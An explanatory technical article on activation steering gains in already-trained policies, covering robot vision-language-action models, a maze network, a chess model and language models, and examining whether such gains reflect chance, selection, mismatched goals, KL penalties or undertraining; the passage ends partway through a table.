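# What steering gains on trained policies reveal about undertraining and premature convergence

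## What a steering gain is and what could explain it

Activation steering changes how a neural network behaves without retraining it. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, called its activations. Steering adds a fixed steering vector to those activations while the network runs, and leaves the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Most work on steering has tried to change a network's conduct, for example to make a language model refuse harmful requests or flatter its users less. Sometimes, though, steering makes a network better at its task. The steering gain is the network's performance with the vector minus its performance without it, on the same test.

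Such a gain is surprising when the network has already finished training for the task. Training is a long search for weights that score well, yet a crude change, the same for every input, raises the score further. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, report that steering improves robot policies that have already been trained with reinforcement learning. Interpreting this result requires some background on how the training works and where it can stop short.

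### Policies and how they improve

A policy is a model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The action may be a step in a maze, a motor command or a token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning the policy acts, something scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected reward,

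$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $\tau$ for one complete attempt and $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of that attempt.

Nobody can average over everything a large model might do, so practical methods estimate from a batch of attempts which way to move the weights. This estimate is the policy gradient. In the form given by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, it is

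$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better that action was than the average. The optimiser takes a small step that makes good actions more probable and bad ones less probable, then repeats the process with fresh attempts. An action the policy never tries contributes nothing to the estimate, however good it would have been.

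When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, a program now often computes the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project Lambert worked on, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It replaced a learned model of human preferences with a function that checks the answer. If the problem is to sum the primes below 20, the program gives a reward of 1 for an answer of 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs unit tests. Ordinary instruction tuning goes through its data once or twice, whereas RLVR can make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. Lambert says this makes the model robust at things the base model could do only sparingly.

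A common algorithm for this is GRPO, which samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

With eight answers of which two are right, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the method's main limitations, because sampling still takes as much compute but the policy does not change.

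Trainers also limit how much training changes the policy. A KL penalty subtracts $\beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the objective, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Many RLVR recipes now leave this penalty out. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the probability of an action. Lambert points out that once a token hits this limit, it gets no gradient, which can keep a rare but important reasoning step rare.

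### Where the vector comes from and how hard to push

In a language model the usual place to steer is the residual stream, the running sum to which each block of the network adds its output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the intervention as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

with $h$ the activations at a chosen layer, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The standard recipe for $v$ is a difference of averages. They collected 500 responses that showed some concept, such as joy, and 500 that did not, averaged the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracted one average from the other.

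One can also train the vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) froze every weight in the model and used ordinary RLVR to train only a vector that started at zero. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for image generators. It also tried a third method, fitting vectors without a reward so that a frozen generator matched the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike an averaged vector, a vector trained on reward has been optimised, so a gain from it partly measures that extra optimisation.

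Steering strength has no natural unit. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), tested strengths up to 5,000 in either direction for one model and only up to 500 for another, because the second model's activations are smaller. In general, gains occur at intermediate strengths, since too little steering has no effect and too much ruins the output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt. When *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) raised the strength from 0 to 0.5 in a small Llama model, accuracy on commonsense questions and school mathematics rose at first but had begun to fall by 0.5.

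Theory also gives a reason to expect no gain. For a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that weak steering along a difference of averages changes the training loss by a non-negative constant times $\alpha^2$, plus smaller terms, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. So a small push in either direction leaves the loss unchanged or raises it. They then steered eleven real language models along directions for concepts such as joy and evil, and the loss on ordinary web text rose in both directions there too. Steering could still improve a particular task, since a model can get worse at predicting web text and better at arithmetic. But if a test shows a gain, then either it measures something other than what training optimised, or training was not perfect, or the gain is not real.

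### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early case of steering in reinforcement learning, though its purpose was not to raise scores. It studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

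The "cheese vector" is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese, at one layer about halfway through the network. It came from a single pair of mazes. In 100 test mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese, while adding it had no effect. For a "top-right vector", adding it drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

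The experiment aimed to redirect the policy from one goal to another, and it shows that a fixed vector, which acts like an extra bias term in the network, can do this without retraining. It does not show a steering gain. If the score had been the amount of cheese found, the natural way to try to raise it would have been to add the cheese vector. Adding that vector had no effect, so a direction that can remove a behaviour cannot always strengthen it.

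### Ways for training to fall short

Several terms for training that ends below its best get used loosely, and they refer to different kinds of thing.

| Term | What it is | What more of the same training would do |
|---|---|---|
| Undertraining | A state of the policy: it would still improve on its training objective | Reward goes on rising |
| Plateau | A region where reward is below its maximum but the gradient is tiny | Reward barely moves, perhaps for a very long time |
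| Local optimum | A point that no small parameter change improves, although a better point exists elsewhere | Reward stays where it is |
| Premature convergence | A course of events: the policy settles on a worse behaviour, on a plateau or in a local optimum, before exploring better ones | Reward stays near its present level |
| Early stopping | A decision by the trainers to end the run, often because results on held-out data have stopped improving | Depends on where they stopped |

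Undertraining is hard to separate from a plateau. If another million steps of the same training would carry the policy off the plateau, the policy is strictly speaking undertrained, but whether to call it that depends on whether a million steps is a realistic budget. Early stopping often leaves a policy undertrained on purpose, so a reward that was still rising at the end of training does not show that anybody made a mistake. A flat reward curve could mean a plateau, a local optimum, or a policy that is already as good as it can get.

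### Six candidate explanations

Someone with a steering gain in hand has these to work through, roughly in order of how cheaply one can check them.

1. Chance or selection. The test was small, or the researcher tried many vectors, layers and strengths and reported the winner. *Playing Devil's Advocate* avoids most of this by choosing the strength on one half of the questions and testing largely on the other.
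2. A test that differs from the training goal. The maze network got its reward for reaching cheese that was always near one corner. A vector that helped it find cheese anywhere would have improved something training never asked for.
3. Deliberate limits on training. A KL penalty or early stopping gives up some reward in exchange for something else the trainers wanted, such as a policy that stays close to the reference model. Steering may just undo part of that bargain.
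4. Unfinished training. Reward was still climbing, and the vector moves the policy some way along a path it was already on.
5. A plateau. Better behaviour exists, but the signal pointing to it is too faint to follow. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries and GRPO samples sixteen answers at a time. About 85% of those groups will contain no correct answer and produce no update.
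6. A local optimum. A robot has learned to shove a block to its target, lifting would work better, and every halfway mixture of the two does worse than shoving. Small steps cannot cross that dip. A large enough steering vector might.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same gain. For example, selection inflates real gains as easily as it creates false ones, so a policy may be undertrained even if its reported gain is too high.

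### Why training missed it, and whether the ability was there

That list omits latent capability, meaning an ability that a model's weights already support but that its usual behaviour seldom shows. The six explanations are possible reasons why training did not achieve the gain, whereas latent capability concerns whether the ability was already in the weights. People often offer it as the alternative to undertraining, arguing that the policy could already do the task and so did not need more training, but they still have to explain why training did not achieve the gain.

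In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) show that intervening inside a model can bring out an ability that plain prompts do not. They trained small image generators on coloured shapes, using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The training set had large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. At intervals during training, they asked the models for a small blue circle, first with a plain prompt and then by adding or subtracting the component inside the network that represented a concept such as blue. The internal intervention worked from about 6,000 training steps onward in all five runs. Plain prompts started working at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

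At step 6,000 of one of the successful runs, the model has a latent capability, because the intervention brings it out. The model is also undertrained, because 2,000 more steps of the same training bring the capability out without the intervention. In a run that never answered the plain prompt, the model also has the latent capability, but more of the same training did not bring it out in the time it had. Park and colleagues saw this on photographs of faces as well. After two million steps, a model still did not produce women in hats on request, although interventions could make it do so from around step 500,000. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it when the occasion calls for it).

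How strongly a steering gain supports the claim that the network already had the ability depends on the vector. Meral and colleagues argue for this claim on the grounds that their vectors are the same for every prompt, so prompt-specific details, such as which words to draw on a sign, have to come from the frozen network. This is a good argument for the prompt-specific part of the work, but it is weaker for the rest, because their set of vectors for one image model contains 288,768 fitted numbers, which can add something the weights lacked. A vector that is just the difference between averages of the network's own activations has much less capacity to do this.

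## Check whether the gain is larger than chance and selection would give

Two success rates from a few hundred trials usually differ by a point or two even when the policy has not changed. If the researcher also tried many vectors and kept the best, the difference grows. Oh and colleagues report gains of 2.0 to 4.0 points in their robot study, which is a good example because gains that small could be affected by both chance and selection.

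### Steering a robot policy after reinforcement learning

The policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. All the steering experiments use one VLA model, called π0.5. It starts from random noise and refines the noise over a few steps into a short sequence of motor commands. At each refinement step, one component of the network receives nothing but the position of that step and outputs vectors that adjust the activations $h$ in every layer:

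$$z = (1 + s) \odot \text{RMS}(h) + b.$$

RMS rescales the activations to a standard size, $s$ stretches or shrinks each number, and the shift vector $b$ then adds an offset to each. Neither $s$ nor $b$ depends on what the robot sees or on its instructions. So $b$ is in effect a built-in steering vector, with one version for each place in the network and each refinement step.

Much of what π0.5 learned from reinforcement learning is stored in this component. On ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, training raised its success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. When Oh and colleagues restored the original weights everywhere except in this component, the success rate was still 87.5%. Another VLA model, GR00T N1.5, kept far less of its improvement in the same test. Training mostly rescaled the old values of $s$ but moved $b$ in new directions. The shift update is $\Delta b = b_{\text{RL}}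 - b_{\text{base}}$.

Oh and colleagues next trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to predict whether each episode succeeded. They measured how far the activations pointed along each shift update, averaged this over the episode, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They fitted it on 70% of the tasks in each benchmark and tested it on the rest. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random successful episode above a random failed one, so guessing gives 50%. On the RL-trained policies, it scored 98.3% on ManiSkill and 90.1% on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark. On three suites of the LIBERO benchmark, it scored 96.6% (Spatial), 97.4% (Object) and 68.0% (Goal).

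For steering they kept only one place and one refinement step, the pair that predicted success best by a related accuracy score called F1. They stepped in only when the activations there departed from the average of successful episodes, and then moved them by the smallest amount that restored it. If $u$ is the shift update scaled to length one and $m$ is the average projection in successful episodes, that amounts to

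$$h \leftarrow h + (m - u^\top h)\,u.$$

The direction is fixed, but the steering strength, $m - u^\top h$, changes from moment to moment, and its sign can be surprising. In the RL-trained policies, a larger projection went with failure at about half of all positions, so steering toward success there pushes against the direction in which training had moved the shift.

All five benchmarks showed a gain on the held-out tasks (success rates in percent):

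| Benchmark | RL-trained policy | With random vectors | With steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 86.7 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 90.0 | +3.3 |
| LIBERO-Object | 94.7 | 94.7 ± 0.0 | 96.7 | +2.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 90.7 | 90.7 ± 0.0 | 94.7 | +4.0 |
| ManiSkill | 90.0 | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 92.0 | +2.0 |
| MetaWorld | 66.7 | 64.1 ± 1.8 | 68.7 | +2.0 |

Oh and colleagues also steered the base policy, the one from before reinforcement learning. Here they added the shift updates at every position at once, multiplied by a fixed strength:

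| Benchmark | Base policy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.0 | 86.4 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| LIBERO-Object | 95.4 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 82.8 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 93.6 |
| ManiSkill | 42.2 | 48.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 63.8 | 89.1 |
| MetaWorld | 42.8 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 69.2 |

At the best strength, steering recovered between 46% and 90% of what reinforcement learning had added. That is good evidence that the shift updates help cause success and do not merely accompany it. The stronger claim, that the updates contain a signal "not fully exploited by the final RL policy", depends on the gains on the RL-trained policies being real, and those gains are much smaller.

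### What 150 episodes can show

The paper does not give the number of test episodes behind the steering results, but one can work it out for LIBERO. Each suite has ten tasks, so the held-out 30% is three tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how LIBERO tests each task from a fixed set of 50 starting states, which gives 150 episodes per suite. 150 is also the smallest number of episodes per suite that could produce all six LIBERO percentages with and without steering.

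On LIBERO-Spatial, then, the policy succeeded 130 times without steering and 135 times with it. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.867 \times 0.133}{150} + \frac{0.900 \times 0.100}{150}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. The gain is 3.3 points, which is 0.9 standard errors. The same sum gives 0.85 for LIBERO-Object (142 against 145) and 1.3 for LIBERO-Goal (136 against 142). Pooling the three suites gives 408 against 422 successes in 450 episodes, a gain of 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the ratio is about 1.75. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time. If ManiSkill and MetaWorld also had 150 episodes each, which their percentages allow, all five together come to 643 against 663 successes in 750. The ratio then drops slightly, to 1.6.

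*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes a gap of this size to random fluctuation. Two models scored 96.7% and 93.3% on LIBERO-Spatial, with a p-value of 0.227. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that telling 60% success from 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same kind of calculation for 86.7% against 90.0% gives about 1,450 trials per policy, nearly ten times as many as LIBERO-Spatial had.

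The fact that all five results were gains is some additional evidence that steering helps. If steering did nothing and each result were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up once in 32 times. But this calculation reuses the same episodes, so the two probabilities are not separate evidence and should not be multiplied together. It also does not correct for selection, which pushes every result up.

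### What paired trials would add

The arithmetic above treats the steered and unsteered episodes as separate samples. On LIBERO they can share their starting states, so that each steered episode has an unsteered twin, and then only the pairs with different outcomes matter. Call $r$ the number of failures that steering turned into successes and $k$ the number of successes it turned into failures. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses

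$$z = \frac{r - k}{\sqrt{r + k}}.$$

For the pooled LIBERO results, $r - k$ is 14, but the paper does not report $r$ and $k$ separately. If steering rescued 14 episodes and broke none, $z$ is 3.7 and chance is a very poor explanation. The unsteered policy failed 42 times, so in the worst case steering rescued all 42 episodes and broke 28, and $z$ is 1.7. The result passes the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96 as long as steering broke no more than 18 episodes.

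Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, calculated similar bounds for published benchmark records. They call a gap inconclusive when the published averages could have come from either a significant or an insignificant table of outcomes. Only 19.8% of the claims to a new best score on LIBERO were provably significant. Under their more lenient one-sided test, the pooled LIBERO steering gain would just pass even in the worst case, though no single suite would.

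The random-vector results suggest that few episodes changed by chance. On LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal, every random vector gave exactly the same success rate as no vector, whereas fresh noise in each run would have made the counts vary by about three episodes. The runs were therefore probably close to repeatable, and if so, the 14 extra successes are stronger evidence than a ratio of 1.75 suggests. But the identical rates also weaken the control, because random vectors that change no net outcomes may hardly have disturbed the robot. Outperforming them shows little about what an equally disruptive vector in a meaningless direction would do. On ManiSkill, the random vectors did change outcomes, and the spread among them, 3.4 points, was larger than the 2.0-point gain.

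The LIBERO gains are therefore more likely real than not, but the true gains on ManiSkill and MetaWorld could easily be zero. Even the LIBERO result rests on only nine tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials, and the same reasoning applies to unseen tasks. Steering also gained most on LIBERO-Goal, where the single-position probe was weakest, at 60.0%. With gains this noisy, the order may mean nothing, but it does not support the idea that steering works because the probe found the right signal.

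Few robot papers report enough to show whether a gain is larger than chance and selection would give. *PhAIL* (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers that tested VLA models on real robots, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. Pairing episodes with and without steering can reduce the number needed. If steering changed the outcome of one episode in twenty, about 350 pairs would usually be enough to detect a 3.3-point gain, compared with 1,450 unpaired episodes with steering and 1,450 without.

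### How picking the best result inflates it

Suppose a researcher tries twenty useless vectors, each on 150 fresh episodes, with a policy that succeeds 87% of the time. Each measured success rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The best of the twenty will on average be 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so it will appear to gain about five points, which is more than any of the gains on the RL-trained policies. π0.5 has 180 positions to choose from (18 layers, with two places in each, times five refinement steps), even before the researcher varies the strength.

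Oh and colleagues avoided the most serious selection bias. They chose the position by how well it predicted success, not by how much steering there helped, and they set the strength by a rule instead of a search. They picked positions for their single-position probes on the training tasks, but for steering they say only that the position had the highest F1 score. If that score came from the test tasks, the choice introduced some selection bias. The base-policy results are more open to this bias because the best of four strengths was chosen on the same episodes used to compute the score, but the gains of 17 points on MetaWorld and 22 on ManiSkill are too large for that to explain.

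The remedy is to choose settings on one set of data and test them on another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four language models. Raj split each behaviour's examples into three sets, one for building the vectors, one for choosing the layer and one for testing. The search covered every layer, then nine strengths in each of the nine layers around the best one. Raj also checked three general benchmarks to choose the final strength, then fixed all the settings. The average change in the probability of the targeted answer was 0.125 on the data used for choosing and 0.124 on the test data, so selection had barely inflated the effect.

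Small margins held up worse in the same experiment. Under the strictest rule, a steered model could lose no more than one percentage point on any general benchmark. Of 24 settings that met this rule on the selection data, 23 kept their effect on behaviour when tested on fresh data, but only nine met the rule again. Raj notes that the rule is sensitive to small samples, so some of the failures may be noise rather than real harm. A steering gain of two points is closer in size to that one-point margin than to a large shift in behaviour.

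A robot study shows the same shrinkage. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to take over the arm briefly when π0.5 stalled. This differs from steering activations, but the statistical problem is the same. Their pooled gain fell from 6.9 points on 768 development pairs to 3.9 points when they ran the same configuration on 3,888 fresh pairs, with the rules of analysis set beforehand.

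### Re-runs, random directions and simpler alternatives

Of the episodes that π0.5 failed on a hammering task, 63.5% succeeded when Sheng and colleagues ran them again with the corrector. That sounds impressive until one learns that 43.2% succeeded when they simply ran the unaided policy again from the same start. The policy samples its movements at random, so many failures are bad luck. If $b$ is now the unaided success rate, $\rho$ the share of failures that the intervention rescues and $\beta$ the share of successes it breaks, then

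$$\text{net gain} = \rho(1 - b) - \beta b.$$

With $b$ at 54.0%, $\rho$ at 63.5% and $\beta$ at 29.1%, the net gain is 13.5 points. A plain re-run also has a high $\rho$, but it turns enough successes into failures to bring the net gain to zero.

If a study steers only after a failure, the measured success rate can rise but not fall. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a real robot first tried each route without steering and succeeded in 37.2% of trials. An operator then switched steering on for the failures, and total success rose to 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials in which steering rescued 16 of 27 failures. Some of those 27 might have succeeded on a second attempt without steering. As an illustration, if the re-run rate from the hammering task applied here, retries without steering would have raised success to about 64%. A random-vector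 control would address this problem only if it also got a second attempt at the same failures.

Several seeds also matter because success rates can vary between identical runs. Sheng and colleagues ran identical code on the same 324 hammering episodes in eleven separate rounds, and the unaided success rate varied over a range of 14.5 percentage points. Comparing a steered policy from one round with an unsteered policy from another could therefore show a large gain even if steering had no effect. Chance alone would explain a range of about 9 points or somewhat more, and they do not attribute the spread to any particular cause. When they fixed the policy's sampling noise as well as the starting state, three repeats of 100 episodes gave the same outcome for every episode. Fixing the noise makes a comparison more precise, but estimating the policy's general performance then requires several noise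 seeds.

Different comparisons deal with different rival explanations:

| Compare steering with | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A plain re-run from the same start | The policy would have succeeded on another try |
| A random direction of the same length | Any push of that size helps |
| A random direction within the activations' main subspace | Any push along directions where activations vary most helps |
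| A vector from the same examples with labels flipped at random | The recipe helps whatever concept it targets |
| A random direction scaled to disturb unrelated outputs equally | Any equally disruptive push helps |
| A tuned prompt, temperature or execution setting | A simpler change does as well |

*SteerCheck* (2026) uses the first three kinds of control direction in this table, and its authors named flipped labels as the strongest before running the test. Raj used random directions of equal length, flipped labels and equal disturbance, with 20 directions of each kind for every setting. The average effect was 0.124 for the real vectors and close to zero for all three controls. Twenty directions are few for a formal test, because even if the real vector beats all 20 random ones, that would happen by chance about once in 21 times.

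Researchers most often leave out the last row of the table. When Ide and colleagues cut the number of planned actions π0.5 carries out between observations from 50 to 10, its success on LIBERO-Object rose from 85.7% to 98.2%, with no training or steering. That is about six times the steering gain on the same suite, though from a different version of the model. Oh and colleagues' policies already took a new observation after every five actions, so most of this improvement was probably not available to them. But Ide and colleagues still saw differences of up to 8.0 points in some models when they compared 5, 10 and 25 actions. In Sheng and colleagues' study, a simple script that moved the arm back to where it had been 120 steps earlier gained 14.9 points on the hammering task, about the same as the learned corrector's 13.5.

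For language models, the obvious setting to tune is sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering against random vectors and against ordinary sampling at five temperatures. For a fair comparison with prompting, a researcher who tried 30 combinations of layer and strength would also try 30 prompts and choose the best on the same selection data.

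### One vector, different inputs

A gain that passes all these checks is still an average, and steering vectors often work unevenly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested them on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a language model's behaviour and personality. Many vectors helped on average but had little effect on some questions and pushed the answer the wrong way on others. Vectors worked more reliably when the pairs of examples used to build them pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of example separated cleanly along the vector.

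*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to disagree, since it found no link across 50 behaviours between the separation of the examples and the success of steering. But Braun measured how well the groups separate, while the later study measured the distance between their averages, which can be large even when the groups overlap. The later study also scored written responses, while Braun used two-choice questions. Neither measure of separation can replace a test on the inputs that matter.

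A steering vector can also outperform random vectors without doing what its name suggests. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared a steering vector with five random vectors of the same length. With the original answer labels, the effect was large, about 4.9 on the paper's standardised scale. Swapping the labels reduced it to zero. If the vector had moved the model toward an answer's meaning, the swap should have made little difference, so the vector was at least partly changing which label the model chose.

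Changing the setting can alter the effect of steering as much as changing the question does. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applied the same vectors to language models in ordinary chat and in agents that use tools over several turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent was 7% of the effect in chat at one steering strength and 111% at another. Raj found that vectors that worked on multiple-choice questions failed in free writing. Pushing the hallucination vector in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering also lowered the models' scores on school mathematics, a skill that Raj's selection rule had not protected, by an average of 10 points.

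For a robot policy, the numbers of rescued and broken episodes, $r$ and $k$, give the same kind of information. A net gain of five successes could come from five rescues and no breakages, or from twenty rescues and fifteen breakages. In the second case, the breakages offset most of the rescues, and a slightly different mix of tasks could turn the gain into a loss.

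## Check whether training aimed at the same goal and was held back on purpose

A steering gain that passes all of those checks may still not be evidence that the optimiser failed. The policy may have been trained for a different goal from the one in the test. Or the trainers may have deliberately held it back, with a KL penalty or by ending the run early, because they wanted something besides reward. These explanations take little work to check, since most of the evidence is in the training settings and logs.

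### Policies trained for something else

Some of the largest steering gains come from tests that have little to do with the policy's training. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a policy trained by reinforcement learning only to fly small quadrotors to goal positions without colliding. They froze its weights and edited its activations so that groups of four would also fly in a square. They measured formation error, the average deviation of the six distances between pairs of quadrotors in a group from those in the target square. Editing cut this error from 0.280 to 0.086, about 3.2-fold.

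These edits do much more than a fixed vector does. Das and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the features that correlated best with how square the formation was. Then they used reinforcement learning, with a reward for good formation, to train a small second network that rescales and shifts those features at every time step. This network also receives the positions of the other robots.

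| | Formation error | Episodes without collision | Robots reaching their goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| With learned editing | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| With one fixed feature direction | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Original policy, fine-tuned for formation | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |

The edited policy scores very slightly worse than the original on the reward used in the original training. The improvement in formation therefore doesn't show that the original training stopped too early. Much of the improvement must come from the second network, which was trained separately on the new goal, because a fixed direction made the formation worse. In another task, the robots had to avoid surveillance cameras, and editing cut sightings per episode from about 3,597 to 1,151. The original policy receives no input about camera locations, so the second network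 had to supply that information.

The fine-tuned policy is the only case here where optimisation seems to have fallen short. Das and colleagues trained its weights on the same formation reward and for the same number of steps as the editing network, but it ended with more than twice the editing network's error. They attribute this to forgetting, because fine-tuning began well and then got worse as the policy lost its ability to navigate.

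A chess model gives a cleaner example, because the intervention was a fixed vector. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter language model on 16 million human games written out as text. Its only objective was to predict the next character. The "skill vector" is the difference between the model's average activations in 2,000 high-skill games and in 2,000 low-skill games. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish:

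| | Win rate without steering | With the skill vector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal games | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| Games starting with 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The gain in normal games is about three standard errors, though it may be slightly inflated because Karvonen reports the best settings found. The gain after random openings is far too large to be due to chance or to this selection of settings.

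A model that predicts human moves well should play badly in a game that looks like the work of beginners, and Karvonen suggests that this is what happened. A probe that estimates the players' skill from the model's activations classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, so the model was probably predicting weak moves. The steering vector overrode that estimate. If this is right, the unsteered model was doing what its training rewarded, and steering improved its play but made it worse at predicting such games. The model would have been less likely to predict weak moves in normal games, which fits the smaller gain there.

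Mismatches can also occur within a single benchmark. Language models are commonly measured by pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. RLVR directly raises pass@1. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. A vector that restored pass@256 would improve a measure that the reward did not directly target.

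The rule for extracting answers also affects scores. When Yuan and colleagues accepted a response if any boxed expression in it was correct, the pre-RLVR model scored higher on every benchmark. Under a stricter rule, a steering vector that only made the model present its answers in the expected format would appear to improve its mathematics.

The direct check is to compare the policy with and without steering on the training objective, using the same kind of inputs as in training. For the chess model, that objective is the prediction loss on human games, and for a robot it is the full training reward, including any terms for speed or smoothness. If steering improves the test score but not the training objective, the test and training goals differed, and there is no need to keep looking for an optimisation failure.

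### How much reward a KL penalty gives up

Suppose that the test and the training reward agree exactly. A KL penalty can still leave reward to gain after training has fully converged. For a single prompt, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ its reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to one:

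$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Putting this into the objective makes the reference model cancel, which leaves

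$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

Next, let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) treats the optima for different penalties as one family of distributions indexed by $\lambda$. Differentiating the formula for the optimum shows how each answer's probability changes along the family:

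$$\frac{d\pi_\lambda(y)}{d\lambda} = \pi_\lambda(y)\left(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\right).$$

Multiplying by $r(y)$ and summing over answers gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\right)^2 = \text{Var}_\lambda(r).$$

Expected reward therefore rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. If some of the policy's answers get more reward than others, a weaker penalty would have produced a policy with higher expected reward.

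The numbers are simple when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p_0$, the optimum succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}.$$

| Success rate of the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
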